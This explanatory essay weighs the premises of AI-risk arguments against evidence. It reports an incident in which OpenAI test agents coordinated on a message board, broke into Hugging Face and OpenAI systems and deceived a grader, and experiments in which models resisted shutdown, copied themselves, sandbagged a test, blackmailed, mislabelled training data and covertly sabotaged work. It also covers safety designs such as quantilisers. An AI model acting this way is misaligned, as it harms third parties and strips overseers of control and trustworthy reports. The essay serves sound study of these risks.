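### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and the transcripts, including unedited chains of thought. They estimate that this material covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth around $400,000.

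The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. They could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them deliberately, though they saw no specific instance of it.

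The investigators also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They agreed with OpenAI on which questions to cover, but OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The main source on both questions is OpenAI's account, which the investigators did not check.

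### The incident and the first four premises

The incident only partly supports the first premise, that stated goals leave out much of what matters. OpenAI's instructions had an important omission: they gave an agent no acceptable way to stop when its task was impossible. The actual grader also didn't require agents to use the specified vulnerability. But the written instructions did, and the agents understood that requirement and tried to get round it. Many of them went wrong less because the wording left something out than because they didn't act on what they knew OpenAI wanted.

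The second premise, that strong optimisation sacrifices what the goal leaves out, fits the events better. The agents put Hugging Face's security and privacy at risk for the sake of a test score. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it allowed them more reasoning. This loosely resembles the models in which a little optimisation is harmless and more of it does damage, but in those models the score rises, and here it did not. The damage was well short of catastrophic. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later.

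The search for general-purpose access is the most direct evidence for the third premise, instrumental convergence. Agents with hundreds of different tasks sought the same credentials, internet access and information. However, nearly all of them were trying to satisfy the same grader, and this shared obstacle explains the similarity just as well as the thesis does, which concerns agents with very different final goals. Some agents volunteered to end their runs, which is evidence against a simple drive for self-preservation.

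The fourth premise is that a system can raise its score by ending the control of whoever instructs it. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any attempt to harm or remove the people in charge. The agents aimed their deceptions mostly at the automated grader. They also tried to get past automated security checks, usually when one blocked their next step, but they only rarely and weakly considered how to avoid detection by humans. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one told the board that its access had ended.

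OpenAI reports that agents attacked its own systems. They set up administrator accounts in the service that hosted the message board and, on 19 July, gained full control of a research cluster, according to OpenAI. This reduced OpenAI's control over its own infrastructure, whatever the agents intended. OpenAI concluded that in an earlier attack on the message board's host service, an agent was trying to complete a task by getting an altered program to run in place of the one it was supposed to break into.

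The evidence on this premise is weakest for the situations that matter most. Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it did not include the days when agents had the most power over OpenAI's systems. The earlier days were not a proper test of how agents respond to shutdown either. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, and found no sign that the agents expected it.

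The agents also had little need to overpower their supervisors, because people had seen warning signs and not acted on them. An internal team at OpenAI noticed a message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, during training. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. When the shared service broke down in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests.

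Narayanan and Kapoor expect trials to reveal such failures before a system has much power. A trial did reveal this one, but the trial itself harmed another company.

### Training, setting and rates

The attack gives clear but limited support to the fifth premise, that a real system will be capable of dangerous shortcuts and disposed to take them. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses in several systems and combined them, so they were capable of the attack. Their disposition to carry it out depended a good deal on how OpenAI had trained them and how it ran the tests.

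OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe beyond the permitted limits became more frequent as training went on. In one task, OpenAI reports, an agent had to save a social media post so that it showed a particular last-updated time, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent eventually took administrator control of its machine, changed the time, and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it, and was also rewarded.

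These examples fit Turner's account, in which a reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. OpenAI did not intend to reward break-ins, but it set some tasks with no permitted solution and rewarded agents that solved them anyway. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the later attack, and nobody has published a comparison with a model trained without such tasks.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The test compared a basic setup with the one customers use, which has a different *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and a different *system prompt* (its standing instructions). OpenAI found that the behaviour "can drop over 100x" in the customer setup. The wording suggests a best case, and the technical report describes the result as preliminary. The report attributes the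 drop to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Because the harness and the prompt changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

Even so, a drop of that size is strong evidence against a fixed drive that appears in all circumstances. It is less reassuring about large deployments. If, for example, 5% of agents would attack outside systems in the basic setup, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.05%, or 10 agents in 20,000. Those 10 would be enough to cause trouble if they could recruit others, as the agent that left the first message did.

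OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents. That combination may be rare, but unauthorised action during security tests is not unique to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

In its August 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs, and if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. The rate applies only to that test and its safeguards, and it doesn't show how serious each action was or whether the agent took it to improve a score.

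## Experiments in which models face shutdown or replacement

The fourth premise is that ending the instructing party's control can serve a system's goal. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments that test this more directly than an incident like the Hugging Face attack can. They tell a model that someone is about to shut it down or replace it, usually in a made-up company or a closed test environment, and watch whether it accepts this or interferes. It is fairly easy to count how often a model interferes but much harder to work out why, and most of the dispute about these tests is over why.

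### A goal pressed with "nothing else matters"

Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for deception, published some of the first widely discussed results in December 2024. In one scenario described by TIME, Claude 3 Opus worked for a fictional company, and the researchers told it to advance renewable energy in the long term, adding, "Nothing else matters." The model then found files showing that the company wanted to keep profiting from its existing energy infrastructure and planned to shut the model down and replace it.

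In one run, the model tried to copy itself onto a new server, overwriting its replacement. When asked what had happened, it gave a deliberately vague answer. It had not actually copied itself, because the researchers had no access to its real files. Attempts at self-copying occurred in 0.3% to 10% of runs, depending on the model.

Taken literally, "nothing else matters" gives a model a goal that leaves out the company's authority. The test therefore shows that some 2024 models, given such a goal, could infer that escaping replacement would serve it, and sometimes acted on that. It is weaker evidence about models with ordinary instructions, although some models behaved deceptively in about 1% of cases without the extra sentence. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said he was not claiming that the scenarios were realistic. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told TIME that results like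 these are fragile, and often wrong by 50% but not usually by 90%.

In another of Apollo's experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a maths test after reading that its developers would remove its mathematical abilities if it scored above 50%. It got 34% of the answers right, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well. It also underperformed when the researchers had given it no goal that required mathematics. Apollo suggested that the model was pursuing a deeper goal of being helpful, which it had acquired in training. If so, a model can resist being changed even when nobody has urged it to pursue a goal.

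### A shutdown warning during a maths test

In 2025, Palisade gave models a series of maths problems, one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. A model could carry on and be shut down before finishing, or interfere with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered, and it still did so in 7 of 100 runs when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) repeats this figure. With only 100 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

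Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test and changed one thing at a time. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it immediately complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| A warning may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
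| The same, but shutdown also means that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has finished | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs in the first row. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. No failures in 1,000 runs suggests a true rate below about 0.3%, but only for that test and that wording.

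Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model had received two orders from the same user and didn't know which took priority. The model's written reasoning also contained signs that it thought the situation was a puzzle. It wondered whether dealing with the warning was the real challenge in a third of the failures in the first version, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures in the second.

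Palisade accepted much of this. A member of the group replied that it had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and that they resisted largely to complete the task. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports on the later version of Palisade's tests, which covered o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. Telling the models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it. The DeepMind researchers found that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs in their own test.

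Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the orders are ambiguous, whoever gives them can say which comes first, and one sentence may be enough. A model with a drive to preserve itself would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its task, and might ignore that sentence. Its developers would then have to retrain it or limit what it can access. The results in the table are hard to reconcile with a strong drive of this kind, because the model complied even when it expected a newer model to replace it. The model could still have a weak preference for preserving itself that clear instructions override.

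However, the fourth premise describes a model treating continued operation as an instrumental goal, which doesn't require a drive to survive. A model that prevents its shutdown so that it can finish some maths problems fits that description. The DeepMind results therefore count against a survival drive but not against the premise. They are still encouraging, because the models stopped resisting shutdown once their instructions ranked it above the task. Those instructions added the condition missing from the goal, but this works only for conflicts that someone has foreseen.

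Two studies from 2026 looked for a preference for self-preservation that doesn't depend on an unfinished task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a model the same performance figures in two roles, first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement. The study counts how often the model favours itself in both roles, recommending against the replacement in the first and for it in the second. The bias was strongest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2%. Models in the first role also invented risks, such as the cost of integrating a new system, that they dismissed in the second. This design controls well for the facts, but the replacement's role is to argue for its own installation, so a model may only be playing an advocate.

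In the other study, University of California researchers found that models also act to keep *other* models running. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither motive fits the usual instrumental account well, since saving another model need not help a model with its own task.

### Blackmail and the emergency alert

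Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (June 2025) put models under more pressure. Its scenario grew out of an earlier test of Claude Opus 4, which the blogger Willison describes in *Agentic Misalignment* by quoting Anthropic's report on that model. In that test, emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

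In the June study, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and found similar behaviour across companies (Fortune, 2025). When a model faced both replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's, blackmail rates for leading models ranged from 65% to 96%, with Claude Opus 4 at the top, according to VentureBeat.

In the most extreme scenario, an executive's life was in danger and the model could let him die by cancelling an emergency alert, which some models did. Anthropic had deliberately contrived this scenario, and the blackmail scenario also left the model few other ways to reach its goal. The rates therefore describe how models behave when causing harm is nearly the only way to succeed, a situation very different from ordinary office work.

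Anthropic then varied the scenario to find out what caused the behaviour:

- *No goal conflict:* the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would pursue the same aims. Most models still blackmailed.
- *No threat of replacement:* some models leaked confidential documents when only their goals were at odds with the company's.
- *Explicit prohibitions:* telling models not to do such things made harmful behaviour less common but did not end it.

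The first variation is the study's best evidence for something like self-preservation, because the replacement would have carried on the model's work. But the models gave mixed reasons. Some argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others doubted the claim that the new model had the same priorities, and a few asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a combination of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup.

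In the third variation, models blackmailed someone even though their instructions forbade it. Uncertainty about which instruction takes priority explains the maths test result, but it is very unlikely to explain this one.

Anthropic later settled on another explanation for blackmail by its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally encouraged it, and concluded that the main cause was too little safety training on acting as an agent. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations without tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it relied on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved machines, and continued the emails as if they were the opening of a dramatic story.

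Two findings support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The remedy for this third possible cause would be broader training in how to behave as an agent. A model that is only continuing a story can still do real harm if it has real tools.

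### What critics say about the tests

The most detailed criticism comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied video recordings and found that trainers had been unwittingly prompting the signs.

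Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in the work on scheming:

1. Researchers and journalists rely too much on anecdotes.
2. Many studies have no hypothesis or control condition.
3. Nobody has specified clearly what would count as scheming.
4. Researchers describe the results in terms of what models want, believe or pretend, which the evidence often doesn't justify.

They argue that a model told to get as many answers right as possible "at all costs" and also to shut itself down has contradictory orders, and will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. They compare this to a model that has to recommend dessert A but reads that dessert B is better. It would waver in the same way, and nobody would take this as a sign of danger. They also note that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and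 ruled out other ways to reach the goal. A model that plays the role of a blackmailer in such a test need not behave the same way outside it.

The dessert comparison is a good argument against inferring a hidden drive from wavering alone. But resisting shutdown, unlike recommending the wrong dessert, can prevent people from correcting the model. If people often give agents conflicting orders, it matters how often agents resolve the conflict by resisting shutdown, whatever the cause.

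Defenders of the tests also reply that a single clear example shows that a model *can* do something dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can illustrate worst cases, but say we can't judge the risk without knowing how often the behaviour recurs and under what conditions. They also concede that their comparison with apes is limited in one respect, because models improve quickly and apes do not, and that waiting for every possible control could make a study obsolete.

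It also matters how hard researchers searched before they found an example. A Palisade researcher acknowledged that outsiders have reason to be sceptical of a result when they don't know this, and said that the group had found shutdown resistance in about the second thing it tried. By contrast, Palisade later paid members of the public for examples of AI agents misbehaving. Turtayev and colleagues report that Palisade received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, and that contributors could keep refining a scenario until it met the criteria. Such examples show what a model can do, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

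Thorstad similarly concluded in 2026 that it would take substantially more evidence than the experiments so far provide to support the larger claim that people might be unable to shut down a system that was causing a catastrophe.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may recognise that it is in a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. In Anthropic's June 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. One reading is that tests understate the danger, because models behave better when they think they are being tested.

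The comparison doesn't establish this because the researchers didn't control which runs the model considered real. Whatever made a run seem real might also have made blackmail seem more natural. Changing the model's awareness directly is more informative, and *steering* does this by adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it was in a test, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios.

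Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research in which models that said they suspected a test often behaved more safely, but also a steering experiment whose effects varied in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a model's statement that it was being tested had little effect on its behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

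Models can suspect a test without writing that down, so counting the times they mention it gives only a minimum for how often they suspect one. A low rate of misbehaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak reassurance. A high rate is also hard to interpret, because a model that takes the scenario for a game may do things it would not do elsewhere.

### After retraining

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original evaluation, compared with a 96% blackmail rate for Opus 4. How much we can infer about behaviour in other situations depends on how the company achieved this improvement.

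One obvious way to reduce misbehaviour is to train a model on situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with about 10,000 examples in which the AI had the chance to misbehave but did not, and the misbehaviour rate on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma.

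The advice conversations are more reassuring because they don't resemble the test, so the model had to apply what it learned to a new kind of situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, reached a near-zero blackmail rate after training on artificial scenarios similar to the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those scenarios. So a model can score well on a well-known test even when developers have only partly fixed the problem.

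In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (July 2026), Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, an AI agent had objected to an experiment that would reduce a model's ability to report on its own states, and the project lead had overruled the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly prevented the experiment from having any effect in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in 8 more. Of the other eleven models, only one acted covertly, in a single run, but most sometimes intervened without permission and told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used covert sabotage in a scenario where the agent itself faced shutdown.

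In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Claude Opus 4 showed a different pattern, though Lynch and colleagues point out that such small numbers are weak evidence either way.

They also warn against ranking models by these results. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might have done worse in a scenario designed around it. Each model also had only 20 runs, so a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The plausible ranges for 5 failures in 20 (roughly 11–47%) and 10 in 20 (roughly 30–70%) overlap.

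Another of their experiments has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. A model acting as a judge had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what they told the judge about how developers would use the label.

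| Judge | Wrong labels if "non-compliant" would train future models not to refuse | Wrong labels if "compliant" would be penalised instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Since the transcripts and the correct answers stayed the same, the stated consequence must have caused the difference. The judges mislabelled transcripts to protect behaviour they approved of in future models and sometimes, as they saw it, in themselves. They were resisting the instructing party's control over training without facing a threat of shutdown. When they had an explicit option to decline, some judges still gave wrong labels, but much less often (4.4% of the time for Mythos Preview and 16.7% for Opus 4.8). Models from other companies mostly gave far fewer wrong labels, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend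 to care about.

### Orders to stop during ordinary work

Most of these scenarios are dramatic, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent doing an ordinary coding task stops when told to. The researchers insert an order to stop into a recording of an agent at work and see how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to verify that the order comes from its operator. One of the researchers is Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorems about shutdown buttons.

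They tested seven models with six different orders at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on recordings from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on those from Terminal-Bench 2, another coding benchmark, and 1.4% on those from real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check. In a further test, they hid a false order to stop in files or data that the agent would read. The correct response was to carry on.

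| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2, with signature check | Without signature check | False orders obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned orders but none of the orders it could verify, and it obeyed only one false order. This looks like caution about who is giving the order, and a way to verify orders solves the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite weakness of stopping for almost anyone, which would let an outsider halt its work.

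Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every case. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. These failures followed a little under 1% of all the orders in those sessions. Kimi K3, for example, verified an order and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. When it received another order to stop, with notice that it had used 95% of its budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

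Such remarks fit Palisade's view that agents resist in order to finish a task. So does the finding that, with the signature check available, agents complied most reliably when they were told in the order that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which left nothing to finish. A wish to survive would not explain this difference. But in about half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified, the agents gave no reason.

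Outside judges found the tests based on real sessions harder to recognise as tests than those based on benchmarks. This makes the low failure rates in the session-based tests somewhat more credible, including the rates of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6. However, a failure in these tests usually means that the agent postponed the shutdown or carried on coding. The tests measure only whether an agent ignores an order to stop, not whether it tries to disable the means of stopping it, which would be much harder to deal with.

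## Ways to bound the goal or weaken the optimiser

Even if the argument is valid, designers can try to build systems for which one of its premises is false. They could give a system a goal it can complete, penalise it for side effects, limit how hard it searches, remove its incentive to stay switched on, or reward something other than results. Each approach has drawbacks, and most give less protection as the system becomes more capable.

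### Goals that a system can finish

The goal "make exactly 100 paperclips" gives a system no use for a 101st. This is meant to break premise 3, since a system that has finished needs no more resources. But a system that maximises its expected score never has a reason to stop checking its count, as with Bostrom's ten paperclips. If success is worth 1, a recount that makes the system 99.99% sure instead of 99.9% adds 0.0009 to its expected score. The word "exactly" also gives it a reason to guard the pile, because somebody might take a clip away or add one.

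Penalising effort would stop the system from recounting. If each recount subtracts 0.001 from its score, even the first isn't worth making. However, the penalty covers only what the designers have thought to measure. If locking everyone out of the building would protect the pile with little measured effort, the system would still do it.

Designers could instead tell the system to accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95% chance of success. This is called *satisficing*. It removes the reason to keep checking, but a plan can meet that threshold and still do terrible damage to something the goal omits. If 1,000 plans pass and 50 of them would hurt somebody, the system may use any of the 1,000, depending on which it finds first. One of them may be to build a second system that maximises the chance of success, since that would also clear 95%. Satisficing therefore weakens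 premise 2 by removing the pressure towards extreme plans, but it does not steer the system away from them.

Cross and colleagues show that if people regard 200,000 of a million possible states of the world as perfect, an agent must be wrong about at least 200,001 states to be catastrophic in their sense. So it helps a great deal if people are easy to please. But their definition counts an agent as catastrophic only if it would bring about the worst however it breaks ties between outcomes it rates equally. An agent that rated every perfect state correctly but also rated one disaster as perfect would not count, although it might choose the disaster.

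### Charging for side effects

Designers can't list every side effect in advance, so a penalty for side effects has to work without such a list. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes penalising an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals, a method called attainable utility preservation. The rationale is that designers will correct a bad goal once they see its results, so until then the agent should remain able to pursue the corrected one. For example, breaking a vase hinders every goal that involves vases, and the corrected goal may be one of them.

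The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect from then on, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for the stated goal and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could collect 10 under each if it did nothing. Pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner lowers one of them to 6. The penalty is 4/20 = 0.2, which costs the agent 0.13 when λ is 0.67, so it walks round the crate if the detour costs less than that.

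The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids a shutdown can achieve more than if it had done nothing, so it is penalised for that too. The method is therefore aimed at premises 3 and 4 as well as at side effects such as broken vases.

Turner and his co-authors tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, without telling the agents what counted as a side effect. An ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The full version, which looked nine steps ahead, avoided the side effect in all five. The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five could be enough.

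Small changes to the method brought the bad behaviour back. One version compared the world with how it would have been had the agent never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. A simpler version that didn't look ahead still disabled the off-switch. In that world, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and later rewards are discounted by 0.4% a step. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 250 in total. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch and collect 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on or shuts down.

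Looking further ahead fixes this case, but a more capable agent could find plans whose effects appear only beyond its look-ahead, or shortcuts valuable enough to be worth the penalty. Raising λ can also stop the agent from finishing its task. In these worlds, finishing ended the game and with it the agent's ability to do anything else, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

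The penalty also measures the agent's abilities, not people's. If the electricity company's system disconnects the remote valley, it can reconnect it at any time, so its own options barely change and the penalty could be close to zero while 1,000 customers have no power. And the method assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true when the system is driving a car at speed.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts λ as the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is more useful than guessing λ, but the rate doesn't reflect how severe each outcome is, so limiting bad outcomes to one in a thousand offers little protection if one of them is irreversible.

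### Choosing among ordinary actions

Satisficing left open which of the acceptable plans a system would pick. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) addressed this with the *quantiliser*. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the plans that human traders make. It ranks them by the stated goal and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how common they are. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser confined to things traders sometimes do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, uses the example of a system told to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

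Restricting the choice to the best fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so expected harm is at most 1/q times its ordinary level. If one ordinary plan in a million would crash the market, a quantiliser with q = 1% picks such a plan with probability at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. A maximiser would pick it every time if it scored highest. Nobody needs to know which plan is the dangerous one, and the bound holds however cleverly the system ranks the plans. This makes it a direct attack on premise 2.

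Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee. If ordinary behaviour has an average hidden cost of at most k, and the hidden effects are never beneficial, then

expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q.

Suppose that ordinary plans cost the public £10 on average that doesn't appear in the profits. With invented profit figures, the guarantee looks like this:

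| q | Average profit | Hidden cost, at most | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1,000 | £10 | £990 |
| 10% | £3,000 | £100 | £2,900 |
| 1% | £5,000 | £1,000 | £4,000 |
| 0.1% | £7,000 | £10,000 | −£3,000 |

Taylor also proved that if k is all the designers know about the hidden harm, no other way of choosing actions gives a better guarantee than the best quantiliser. The guarantee depends on the cap on how much each action's probability can rise. The penalty that Kwa and colleagues studied has no such cap, so a model could raise the chance of a one-in-a-billion answer to one in a hundred and incur only a small penalty. A quantiliser with q = 1% could raise it only to one in ten million.

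The bound covers only one choice, but agents make many. A one-in-10,000 risk of a crash, taken 10,000 times, gives a 63% chance of at least one crash. Quantilising each step of a plan separately can increase the risk much more. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each of which people take one time in a hundred. People would cause it once in a million attempts, but an agent that quantilises each step with q = 1% could cause it every time. Designers can instead apply q once to whole plans, but then they need a trustworthy distribution of whole plans, and few complete examples exist of projects that take months.

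The guarantee also gives little protection when a harmful action is rare only because people seldom try it. Suppose one ordinary trading plan in 200 involves insider dealing, and these plans make the most money. They fill half of the top 1%, so a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% commits a crime half the time. That is exactly the limit the bound sets, 0.5% divided by 1%. Human traders mostly refrain because of the law and their consciences, neither of which is reflected in the profits. Rarity can also mislead when thousands of copies of a system run at once, because a trade that is harmless when one person makes it may crash the market when all the copies make it.

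The condition that hidden effects are never beneficial also matters. Suppose half of all plans have a hidden benefit of £1 million and the other half have a hidden cost of £1 million. The average hidden effect is zero, so k is zero, but the more profitable half could be exactly the harmful half. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

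*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, raises practical doubts about where a trusted distribution would come from and who would set the acceptable risk. Allowing more risk seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. A quantiliser also has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds other agents. For example, traders occasionally write profit-maximising programs, and doing so could easily rank in the top 1% of their actions.

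Carey's experiments compared quantilisers with maximisers and imitators in three simulated tasks whose reward was slightly wrong. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward. The quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three tasks because the maximiser exploited the faulty reward each time. A quantiliser with q = 1% also clearly beat the imitator on the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The pinball data came from 380 human games, so the best 1% is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

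These results are modest, but Cross and colleagues still take their proofs as a reason to prefer designs like quantilisers over relying only on pre-deployment tests. Their reasoning is that if nobody can rule out a catastrophic flaw in an agent's values, it is safer to limit how hard the agent pursues them.

### No preference about shutdown

A quantiliser still has a reason to avoid shutdown if ordinary ways of avoiding it score well. The off-switch game dealt with premise 4 by leaving the robot unsure of what people wanted. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between *trajectories* (courses of events) of equal length. If it has five more steps either way, it would rather collect three coins than one. It has no preference between a short trajectory with one coin and a long trajectory with a hundred, and adding coins to the long one doesn't change that. Thornley's First Theorem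 doesn't apply to this agent, because the theorem concerns agents that prefer one outcome of the button to the other.

According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this in 2026. The agents collected coins in small grids where stepping on a button made the game last longer. The training reward paid less for coins when an agent kept choosing the same length. The researchers then scored the agents on two measures. *Neutrality* is

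−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent reaches each half the time and 0 if it always reaches the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given how long the game lasted. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

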